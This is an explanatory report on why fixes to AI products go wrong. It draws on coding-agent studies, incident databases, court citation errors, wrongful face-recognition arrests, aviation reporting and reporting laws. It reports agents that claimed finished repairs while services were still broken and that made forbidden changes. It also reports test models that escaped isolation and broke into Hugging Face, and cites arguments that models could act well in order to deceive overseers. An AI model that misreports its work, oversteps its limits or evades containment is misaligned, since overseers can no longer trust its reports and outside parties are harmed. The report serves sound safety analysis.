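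This doesn't mean that half of the fixes failed, because maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. They rejected others because the patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which correspond to ineffective and displacing fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this version of the test is contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Rates based on it may not hold for unfamiliar problems.

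An agent's own tests don't reliably show whether a fix works either. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, often ran the same test file that contained the hidden grading tests. When its run passed, the patch still failed the hidden tests 28% of the time.

### What happens after developers accept AI-written code

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed AI-written changes that popular open-source projects had accepted, mostly in the first half of 2025. Only some of these changes were bug fixes, so the study measures how often new code needs repair, not how often repairs fail.

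Of 4,505 changes, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a fix that touched the same file. When the researchers checked whether the later fix corrected the earlier change, they found that it did for 4.5% of the 4,505. This stricter rate leaves out faults that developers corrected in another file, corrected after 30 days or never found.

In the period with data on both agents and humans, 3.7% of the agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of the humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

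*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. It used keywords such as "crash" and "fix" to identify repairs, then traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they compared agents with people in the same projects and checked the follow-up fixes. But the difference is small in both studies, and the agents studied are now more than a year old.

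### AI agents repairing live systems

The trials by Fu and colleagues more closely resemble repairing a product in use. They planted faults in running business software and gave AI agents an hour to repair each one. The researchers then kept sending traffic to the system, restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent hadn't damaged anything else. The agents failed in 1,948 of 3,000 trials. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in about 64% of its trials.

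| Problem | Trials | Share of all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The repair held at first, but not after a restart or a new trigger | 782 | 26% |
| The agent reported success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 | 25% |
| The agent changed a setting that the task didn't allow | 448 | 15% |

A trial could have more than one problem. The repairs that didn't last would have looked like successes in a quick check. The forbidden changes risked replacing one failure with another, but the researchers didn't measure whether each one did.

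Some tasks had several faults. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent made only part of the necessary changes, and in 549 of them it declared the job complete. Only 15 of the 595 partial repairs passed. In other trials, the agent made every necessary change and then spoiled the result. In 38 trials, for example, it corrected the number of database connections but later raised it past the permitted maximum.

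A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct fix. Fu and colleagues cite another test, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid fix. They also cite a database test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Researchers choose difficult problems for these tests, so the failure rates are probably higher than a company would see in everyday repairs.

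### Why well-known cases can't supply a rate

Knight Capital's attempted fix, which made the failure worse, is famous because the failure was very expensive. Robodebt and Waymo's school bus violations are well documented for similar reasons. Journalists and regulators have little reason to describe a chatbot error that was permanently fixed the next day.

This selection can greatly distort a rate. Suppose companies make 1,000 fixes, and 20 of them (2%) make the problem worse. Journalists and investigators describe half of those 20, but only 1% of the other 980. The published cases then include 10 fixes that made the problem worse and about 10 that didn't, so the rate appears to be about 50% instead of 2%. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct the estimate.

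Companies' own accounts can understate how often fixes fail, because a company can choose which repairs to describe and when to stop measuring, and it has more to gain from publishing a success. Most failed fixes probably go unreported, so the size of the overall bias is unknown.

Masking fixes are a particular problem because they remove the evidence researchers would count. For example, a survey of complaints would have counted the shop's notice about slow refunds as a success.

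Suppose a team makes 100 fixes, of which 10 are ineffective, 10 displacing and 10 masking. It notices nine of the ineffective fixes, because the same complaints keep arriving, but only five of the displacing ones and one of the masking ones. It records failure rates of 9%, 5% and 1%, although the true rate of each is 10%. A low recorded rate of masking or deepening fixes is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

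### How undetected failures change the estimate

If a team knows that a share *d* of its fixes failed, and a share *u* of all failed fixes goes undetected, the true failure rate is *d*/(1 − *u*). For a team that made 100 fixes last year and knows that 12 failed, the true rate is 0.12/(1 − *u*).

| Share of failed fixes that go undetected | True number of failed fixes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 |
| 25% | 16 |
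| 50% | 24 |
| 75% | 48 |
| 80% | 60 |

The same record could come from a team that usually succeeds or one that usually fails. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to the share of failures that go undetected as that share rises. An increase from 0% to 25% adds only four failures to the estimate, but an increase from 75% to 80% adds twelve.

The team can estimate the number of hidden failures by auditing a random sample of the 88 fixes it believes succeeded. If it rechecks 40 and finds that 6 (15%) have failed, that rate suggests about 13 hidden failures among the 88, for a total of 25 instead of 12. Because the sample is small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 38, but even 17 is well above the team's count. The audit has to use a measure that played no part in the original fix, or it will miss the masked failures again.

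### What the figures allow

The table sorts the closest available rates by the kind of wrong fix. None comes from a representative sample of fixes to AI products.

| Kind of wrong fix | Closest rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or incomplete | Below 22–33% | Bugs in Eclipse and Mozilla with more than one revision, some of them planned |
| Displacing | At least 3.9% | Fixes for Linux regressions that caused another regression |
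| Incorrect in any way | At least 14.8–24.4% | Fixes to released operating systems that were wrong and affected users |
| Masking | None | |
| Deepening | None | |

These figures support the claim that wrong fixes are a normal part of maintaining software, even for skilled developers. In the operating systems, at least one fix in seven was incorrect. At the same rates, an AI product team that made 50 fixes a year would get 7 to 12 wrong. The true number could be higher, because a change to a trained model can affect unrelated behaviour, or lower, because many fixes to AI products are simple settings changes that a team can quickly undo.

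An AI-written fix that passes the available tests can still have a substantial chance of being wrong. That chance might be below 10% or close to half, depending on the model, the tests and the definition of wrong.

The figures don't show that most fixes to AI products fail, or that AI developers are worse at fixing their products than other developers. The documented cases show that deepening fixes happen, but not how often, so calling them rare or common would be a guess. If researchers followed 300 randomly chosen fixes, using a check that can detect deepening, and found no cases, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%.

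## What incident databases show about repeated failures

Public databases of AI failures contain many similar entries, but seldom enough information to show whether companies keep choosing the wrong fix. The entries describe the harm fairly well, but they rarely explain the cause and hardly ever record whether a repair worked.

### Four databases

Editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), public since November 2020, from news articles, court papers and other public documents. Anyone can submit a report. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that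 is about to hit someone, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and stops itself.

Each entry has a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and names the system, its developer, the organisation using it and the people harmed. Editors can attach responses, such as a recall, a corrected document or a refund. Notes about later developments are optional, and no standard field records whether a response worked.

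The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects entries for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically, using a news service that, according to the OECD, covers 150,000 sources. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort the stories about AI into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The monitor also labels the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and how independently the system acted.

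The automatic labels are not always reliable. In November 2026 the monitor classified an Indian police chief's warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, but according to its own summary, the attacks had led to significant financial fraud. In September, the OECD listed two hazards on the same day for what was apparently one story, a call by the heads of AI companies to slow development. When researchers demonstrated that AI tools could exploit a flaw in the US state of Georgia's voting equipment, the OECD counted the demonstration as an incident. The AIID would normally record this as an "issue", its term for a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

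AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project about risks to companies' reputations, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now a public resource that covers controversies as well as harm. Its fields include location, industry, technology and system, but only paying members can see its data on impacts.

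According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by kind of risk, severity and other features. The tracker doesn't collect incidents itself.

| Database | What it counts | How entries are made | Latest available total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Harm and near harm | Editors write them from public reports | Numbered up to 1,618 in July 2026 |
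| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Language models label news stories | About 18,935 in November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Contributors, partly from public submissions | Over 1,000 in an old, undated count |
| MIT tracker | AIID entries | A language model classifies them | 1,600 |

The AIAAIC figure comes from a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The databases' totals aren't comparable. Between mid-September and November 10, 2026, the OECD monitor grew by about 1,300 entries, or 23 a day, while the AIID added 466 in the year to July, or 1.3 a day. The OECD monitor accepts warnings and predictions, and its software can add entries without an editor.

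### What the counts measure

The number of recorded incidents is rising. Stanford's annual AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the cybersecurity consultancy RockCyber. There were fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Globaia. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database relies on media reports, so it probably misses many incidents, and that its editors still add incidents to past years.

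According to the database's roundups, editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the latest batch into ten groups. The table compares them with the groups in Atherton's previous roundup, and combines two of that roundup's groups that cover agents and cybersecurity.

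| Group | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
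| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Public authorities and civil rights | 7 | 8 |
| Other economic harm and profiling | 3 | 5 |
| All | 109 | 148 |

Atherton warns that these groups partly reflect what the editors researched and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Of the 25 political entries from May to July, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, because Atherton searched its local news for earlier cases. Without them, the group would have shrunk from 16 entries to 11 instead of growing to 25. The number of entries about failures of physical systems more than doubled, but only 4 of the 18 new entries have an incident date in those three months, and others go back to 2023.

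An entry can also cover one failure or many. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 has a single entry for the at least 19 times Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. One false citation in a lawyer's filing can get its own entry.

The MIT tracker's trends have similar limits. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud rose. A smaller share doesn't mean that fewer systems malfunctioned. If 40 of 100 incidents are malfunctions in one year and 60 of 300 are in a later year, their share falls from 40% to 20% even though their number rises by half.

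### Why the entries rarely identify a cause

Strictly, a recurrence is a later failure of the same kind from the same cause. As with repeated incidents in cloud services, researchers can blame a recurrence on a fix only if they know what caused each failure and what changed between them.

The AIID uses the term "variant" for a separate event that involves the same system as an earlier incident and has similar causes and harm. This is narrower than recurrence, which can involve different systems. If two companies' chatbots promise refunds they can't give because both were trained on customer ratings, the second failure is a recurrence but not a variant.

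Editors of the AI Incident Database usually have to work from public documents that leave out the technical details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records what a system was for, how it worked and which technical faults may have caused the harm. It marks each label as known or potential. At the time, 188 of more than 750 incidents, about a quarter, had these labels, and a separate classification of harm covered 214. Many incidents don't need a technical label, such as those in which a scammer does harm with an image generator that works as intended.

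Even the developer may not know what caused a failure. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete or lost, and customers may have altered the system. Requiring companies to report failures would therefore reduce uncertainty about the causes but not eliminate it.

The MIT tracker's "causal" classification records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release, but not why the system failed. The invented online shop's false refund promises would get the same labels whether the chatbot had used an old help page or learned to please customers, so the labels would not help a team choose a fix.

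Judging the severity of harm from these reports is also difficult. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on harm was only 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Several language models matched the experts' later consensus at least that well. Most models did much worse at classifying incidents by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. One model then reached the experts' level, but the researchers had tested it on the same ten incidents they used to write the new instructions. They plan to use separate incidents in a larger study.

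### Invented citations in court

Lawyers were filing citations invented by chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The case became famous, and some judges began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text an AI had drafted.

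The problem continued in the May to July roundup, where 11 of the 19 entries on faulty documents concern courts or tribunals, with incident dates from August 2024 to May 2026. Five of their titles mention sanctions. Organizations that reportedly filed documents containing errors include Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, and the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales. An Indian company law tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in a decision. The previous roundup mentions a US Justice Department attorney's brief with apparently fabricated quotations and lawyers sanctioned by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

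The number of recorded cases could rise even if fines work. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year, and 1% contain an invented citation. Two years later they file 100,000, and fines and warnings have reduced the rate to 0.3%. The number of bad documents has still risen from 100 to 300. Judges and opposing lawyers may also check citations more carefully than they did in 2023, so they would catch more of the invented ones.

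Under the AIID's rules, successful checks normally go unrecorded. An invented citation counts as an incident when it enters a court filing or another document with consequences, but editors normally leave it out if a lawyer finds it in a private draft. A law firm whose new procedure stops 99 errors and misses one could therefore get a single entry, the same as a firm with no procedure that makes one error.

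The entries show that no remedy has ended the problem. Switching from a general chatbot to a legal research product isn't enough by itself. One entry concerns false quotations that reportedly came from CoCounsel, a tool sold by Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Fines and certificates are weak actions on the hospitals' scale because they depend on every lawyer remembering to check.

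As a stronger remedy, the court's electronic filing system could look up every citation and return any document that cites a case it can't find. This would catch invented cases whoever wrote the document and whichever tool they used. It would miss false quotations from real cases unless the software also compared each quotation with the original decision. It wouldn't catch a lawyer who cites a real case for something the judge didn't decide. Courts could test the system on a year of old filings before introducing it, and count how many valid citations it rejects.

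### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, even if the suspect isn't in the collection. If police search 10 million photographs of other people, and the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a million, they will get about 10 false matches. With a version that makes a tenth as many errors, they will still get about one, and that person will probably look very much like the suspect.

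Detroit's police tried more than once to prevent wrongful arrests based on face recognition. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after face recognition software matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to his driving licence photo. The department's policy was to treat a match only as a lead that officers had to confirm. But in February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. A face search had returned her as a possible match, and the victim then picked her photo from a line-up.

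The line-up depended on the face search, so it wasn't a separate piece of evidence. The software had chosen Woodruff because she resembled the woman in the video, so it isn't surprising that the victim also saw a resemblance. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed to stronger rules. Officers may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence, such as proof that the person was near the scene.

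This is a better fix because it doesn't rely on people recognising a lookalike. Its weakness is that it applies only in Detroit. The AIID's three latest roundups include four wrongful arrests or detentions linked to face recognition elsewhere in the United States:

| Place | Incident date | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | June 2021 | Police relied on a match to arrest and detain Kimberlee Williams |
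| Reno, Nevada | September 2023 | A casino's system misidentified a man, whom police then arrested |
| Florida | August 2024 | Police arrested Robert Dillon, who fishes for crabs, after a false match |
| Tennessee and North Dakota | Not given in the roundup's summary | A woman from Tennessee spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota |

These cases show that an effective rule in one police department doesn't protect people in another. They don't show that Detroit's latest rules failed, since none of them happened there. At least two also predate the 2024 settlement, although editors added the Maryland case only in 2026. To find out whether the rules work, researchers would need the number of searches, matches, arrests and mistaken arrests in departments with and without them. A department may learn that an arrest was mistaken only if the person has a good alibi.

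More accurate facial recognition software would reduce false matches and is worth having, especially because a system in the United Kingdom reportedly made more of them for Black and Asian people. But officers may also trust it more, and the people it still wrongly matches may look more like the suspect, which makes them harder for a witness to rule out. If a department buys better software and relaxes its rules on evidence, wrongful arrests could become more common.

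### AI models that entered outside systems during tests

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, because criminals might use the models for this. The models are supposed to attack only practice systems. Between July and September 2026, four companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. METR found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases.

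One diagnosis is that the test environment was poorly isolated. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. If the environment had been sealed, no outside system would have been affected. Another is that the models themselves behaved wrongly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in those four cases.

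Both diagnoses can be right, because the break-ins required a way out of the test environment and a model that used it. Closing the way out is the stronger fix during a test, since it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But companies also sell these models to customers who give them internet access on purpose, and isolation can't protect anyone in those cases.

OpenAI's published changes mostly concern isolation. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the barriers, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI made these changes after a further problem in September, when a research model gained limited internet access and the company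 paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. The September problem shows that OpenAI's isolation was still imperfect two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The model may have got out by a different route, so the problem doesn't show that a particular repair had failed.

Anthropic's diagnosis implies that it needs to change how its models behave as well as how it isolates them. In October it gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff, and it can't veto their reports. This should help outsiders check later repairs, but it doesn't change the models. Meta and Google confirmed that the break-ins happened, but their confirmations don't show whether either company accepted the same diagnosis or fixed the right problem.

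A company could test the two repairs separately. To test isolation, it could place one sealed environment inside another and let its models try to escape the inner one. To test behaviour, it could leave a route open from the inner environment to a system in the outer one that convincingly looks like a real company's, and count how often the model stops. If a new model never escapes the inner environment when it is sealed, but always attacks the apparent company when it finds an open route, only the isolation has improved.

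The databases were of limited use as an early warning. The AIID has an entry for an Anthropic test on April 7, 2026, in which a model reportedly posted details on public websites of how to escape its test environment. That entry is number 1613, while the Hugging Face break-in of July 11 is number 1604, so someone who relied only on the database would have learned of the April event too late for it to serve as a warning. The OECD monitor combined OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures in one entry with general warnings about cyberattacks, so a count of its entries would understate how often failures were repeated.

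### What aviation does differently

The AI Incident Database compares its work to air accident investigation. Since 1970, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen to about one eighty-first of their 1970 level. Aircraft, navigation and training also improved greatly, so investigations can't be credited with the whole decline, but they give aviation a source of information that AI largely lacks.

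Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report the mistake and what contributed to it, such as a confusing chart or a tired crew, even if nobody else noticed. NASA removes the names before it shares the report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it didn't involve an accident or a crime.

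This system is better than news reports at finding causes because the people who report were there. It also picks up near misses that newspapers would never cover. A similar system for AI could collect reports of masking fixes that public databases are likely to miss. For example, an engineer could report that a filter had been hiding false refund promises for six months, or that a fix worked only in the company's own tests.

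NASA's reports can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary and some people report more than others. Copying the system would also be harder in AI. NASA can offer protection because the regulator agreed not to punish honest mistakes, but an AI engineer may be more afraid of an employer than of a regulator. A detailed report about a well-known product could also identify the company without naming it.

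### What reporting laws will add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report within 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

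These laws will provide reports from companies that have the logs, including some about failures the public never hears of. California also protects employees who report serious dangers. But its law defines "critical" narrowly. The term covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it, harm on a catastrophic scale, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. It excludes invented citations and wrongful arrests, and may exclude the break-ins during tests, since nobody was hurt.

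In a report to California, the developer must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to identify the cause in the report or to follow up on whether a repair worked. The state's public records law exempts the reports from disclosure, although the state must publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027. Researchers will therefore get a better count of a few very serious events, but probably not enough detail to recognise a recurrence.

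A few more questions would make any of these reports much more useful for studying fixes:

- What was the cause, and how sure is the company?
- What did it change, on what date and in which version?
- How often did the failure occur before and after the change, and out of how many uses?
- Has the company seen the failure before, in this product or another one?
- Six months later, has it returned, and has anything else gone wrong because of the change?

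Companies would have good reason to keep some answers confidential, especially those describing a weakness that attackers could still use. A regulator could collect the full answers and publish only the kind of failure, the kind of fix and the result.

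## Why teams choose wrong fixes, and what changes the choice

Even a complete record of a failed fix may not explain why a capable team chose it. Researchers have studied how people respond to failures at work, mostly in factories and hospitals, and found that a wrong fix often suits the person who makes it. That person can get on with the day's work, and somebody else may have to deal with the fault when it returns. The evidence from AI companies is more limited and comes mainly from interviews.

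### Quick repairs crowd out lasting ones

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, examined more than a dozen cases of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from cars to telecommunications. Most of these companies fell into what the researchers call the capability trap, which four feedback loops produce together:

- Working harder: when output falls short of the target, managers press staff to work longer and faster, and output rises at once.
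- Working smarter: managers can instead give staff time to remove the causes of poor output. The gain lasts, but it takes months to appear in a simple process and can take years in a complex one.
- Taking shortcuts: staff under pressure run out of spare hours, so they skip maintenance and improvement. Output rises again, because neglected machines and procedures take time to decay.
- Reinvestment: once the decay shows, output falls, pressure grows and staff have even less time to remove causes. This loop can also run the other way, since fewer breakdowns leave more time to prevent the next ones.

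Suppose two AI product teams each have 40 working hours a week and 15 recurring faults. Each fault takes two hours a week to patch or 20 hours to remove for good, and a new fault appears every four weeks. One team spends its spare hours on new features, while the other spends them removing faults until hardly any are left.

| Start of week | Features first: faults | Features first: weekly hours for features | Repairs first: faults | Repairs first: weekly hours for features |
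|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 13 | 18 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 21 | 20 | 0 | 1 | About 34 from now on |

After 12 weeks, a manager would see that one team had spent 96 hours on features and the other had spent none. By the end of week 24, the second team has overtaken the first, which can't easily change course by then. With 18 faults, the first team has only four spare hours a week, enough to remove one fault every five weeks, while a new one arrives every four. It needs extra staff or a smaller workload to reduce the number of faults.

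Managers in this trap tend to misread their success. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each person and decides that the staff are slacking. Under pressure, the staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees the six hours and concludes that laziness was the problem, although extra effort supplied only a third of the gain. When performance falls months later, more pressure seems the obvious response.

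Staff make this harder to notice by hiding problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped somebody else's would come out first. Companies also promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and those people then favoured others like themselves.

The study is good evidence that the trap exists. It doesn't measure how often the trap leads to a wrong fix, and the researchers' simulations illustrate their theory but don't test it. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, suggests that the same pattern led to the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis. AI teams face similar time pressure, which favours adding a line to a system prompt over retraining the model.

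### Working round the fault

The best data on how often people fix only the immediate problem come from a study of hospital nurses. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses encountered 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were problems such as missing medicine or broken equipment.

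In 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. In the other 7%, they also told somebody about the problem, which was enough for the researchers to count it as an attempt at prevention. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and the people who supplied it didn't learn about the shortage. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures of this kind.

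These nurses were conscientious. Nine of the ten the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. Most of those interviewed took satisfaction in solving problems alone, and 70% believed their manager expected it. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the nurses had "nothing left over" after getting each patient what they needed.

Reporting a fault can also be a poor use of time for the person who does it. Suppose missing linen delays one nurse on a ward by five minutes every day, and half an hour of phone calls would end the problem. The ward as a whole recovers that half hour in six days. But if 20 nurses share the delays equally, the one who makes the calls saves an average of 15 seconds a day and needs 120 days to recover the time.

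Breakdowns in passing information or materials to the nurses caused 91% of the problems, so the people who could prevent them worked in other departments. At AI companies, too, the people who see a problem may be unable to fix its cause. At the invented online shop, support staff hear about false refund promises, but another team decides what the chatbot trains on. Under Robodebt, people could see that their fortnightly income figures were wrong but couldn't change the formula.

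### Targets that penalise the real repair

A supervisor at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that team leaders had to reach a daily number of packs, so if a fifth of the parts were waste, they ran the line faster instead of stopping to find out why. Suppose such a line makes 1,000 parts a day, 200 of them bad. Stopping for a day to remove the cause loses 800 good parts. The repaired line makes up that loss within four days, but the team leader still misses the target on the day of the repair.

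Facebook judged corrections to its ranking score partly by their effect on that same score. Similarly, OpenAI relied on users' approval to test GPT-4o. People who trusted these numbers had a reason to leave the underlying problem unfixed.

Targets can also change while a team is testing. One engineer in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described a recommender change that was producing a large gain, but the team had to drop it when the company switched to a different measure of success. A repair that takes three months to show results is more exposed to this risk than a patch that works within days.

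### How machine-learning teams describe their choices

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed 267 others. They asked how teams dealt with products that worked worse for some groups of people. Most interviewees said their teams thought collecting better data was the most important fix. Research at the time mostly took the data as given and tried to correct the model, so the available tools often didn't address what the teams saw as the main problem. Many of those tools also needed each person's race or gender, which teams often knew only for larger groups.

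Teams had trouble predicting which groups a product might fail. Some product managers first said they had encountered no unfairness, but when the interviewer asked about unexpected problems, they remembered a case they hadn't thought of as unfairness. The sample could be skewed in either direction, since the researchers sought out teams that had been in the news, while many people they contacted refused to talk for fear of bad publicity.

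The 18 engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, who used the filters and rollbacks described earlier, also had trouble finding the causes of failures. Several debugged without a systematic method. "I just sort of poked around," one said. Almost every bug seemed unique, but different bugs produced similar symptoms, such as a model that did well in tests and badly after release. One engineer ignored most automatic alerts because about 90% needed no immediate action. Another received the correct answers at least two weeks after the model made its predictions, and by then nobody cared what had gone wrong.

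Some teams also worked on the wrong part of the product. One engineer recalled a machine-learning team that kept building better models without improving the overall system. Then someone on another team changed one setting in the conventional software, and the system worked much better. The machine-learning team had focused on models because it had the staff and equipment to experiment with them.

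Both studies predate the spread of products built on large language models. A company that rents its model has fewer options than the engineers in those studies had. It can change the prompt, the tools and the filters, but usually can't inspect or alter the model's original training. If the training caused the failure, a masking fix may be the best the company can do until the model's supplier acts.

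### When trial and error stops working

Teams that choose badly can still learn from the result if they notice it and get another chance. Some AI safety researchers argue that the most dangerous failures may not allow this. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes the argument in four steps:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works.
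2. If this process can make AI systems do what people want, humanity will probably survive, because developers can correct problems as they see them.
3. Catastrophes are therefore likely mainly where the process breaks down.
4. People who want to prevent catastrophes should concentrate on those cases.

The process works only if a failure is visible, people survive it and they explain it correctly. Wentworth gives reasons to doubt each condition. An AI system's capabilities could jump so suddenly that its developers get no second try. It could behave well to deceive them. Some harm takes decades to appear. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly in every short test. Developers may also not know what to look for. A medieval lord who watched an enemy make gunpowder would have seen a strange ritual with dung and charcoal. If one adviser predicted an explosion and another predicted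 magic, he couldn't have known which to believe.

Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the messages stop but customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth argues that training a model on people's ratings similarly corrects some faults and makes the rest harder to see, which would make it a deepening fix.

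GPT-4o's flattery partly supports this, since the A/B test missed it, but OpenAI recognised the fault within days of release. Wentworth would presumably answer that a more capable model could also fool the public.

The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest, because developers have to do more than see a problem. The nurses could see that the linen was missing, but they left nearly all the causes of such problems in place, even though those causes were seldom technically difficult. A catastrophe could come from a visible fault that everyone patched without removing it, which is a reason to work on ordinary repair as well as on hidden failures.

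*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) focuses on proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for what people want. A campaign can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but not whether voting for her would bring about the society Bob wants. Christiano expects people to notice and fix misleading proxies at first. As AI systems take over more of the economy, he expects the fixes to become too complicated for people to work out, so people will rely on more automated trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure.

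Christiano also considers systems that seek influence and behave well while people can still correct them. Promptly fixing small failures would then have a drawback, because people might never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act before an irreversible one occurs. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI draws nearly the opposite lesson from the difficulty of predicting failures. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves step by step, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Some of the company's experience supports this. After it began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, OpenAI reported that it had learned far more about misuse than it could have from research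 alone, and that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

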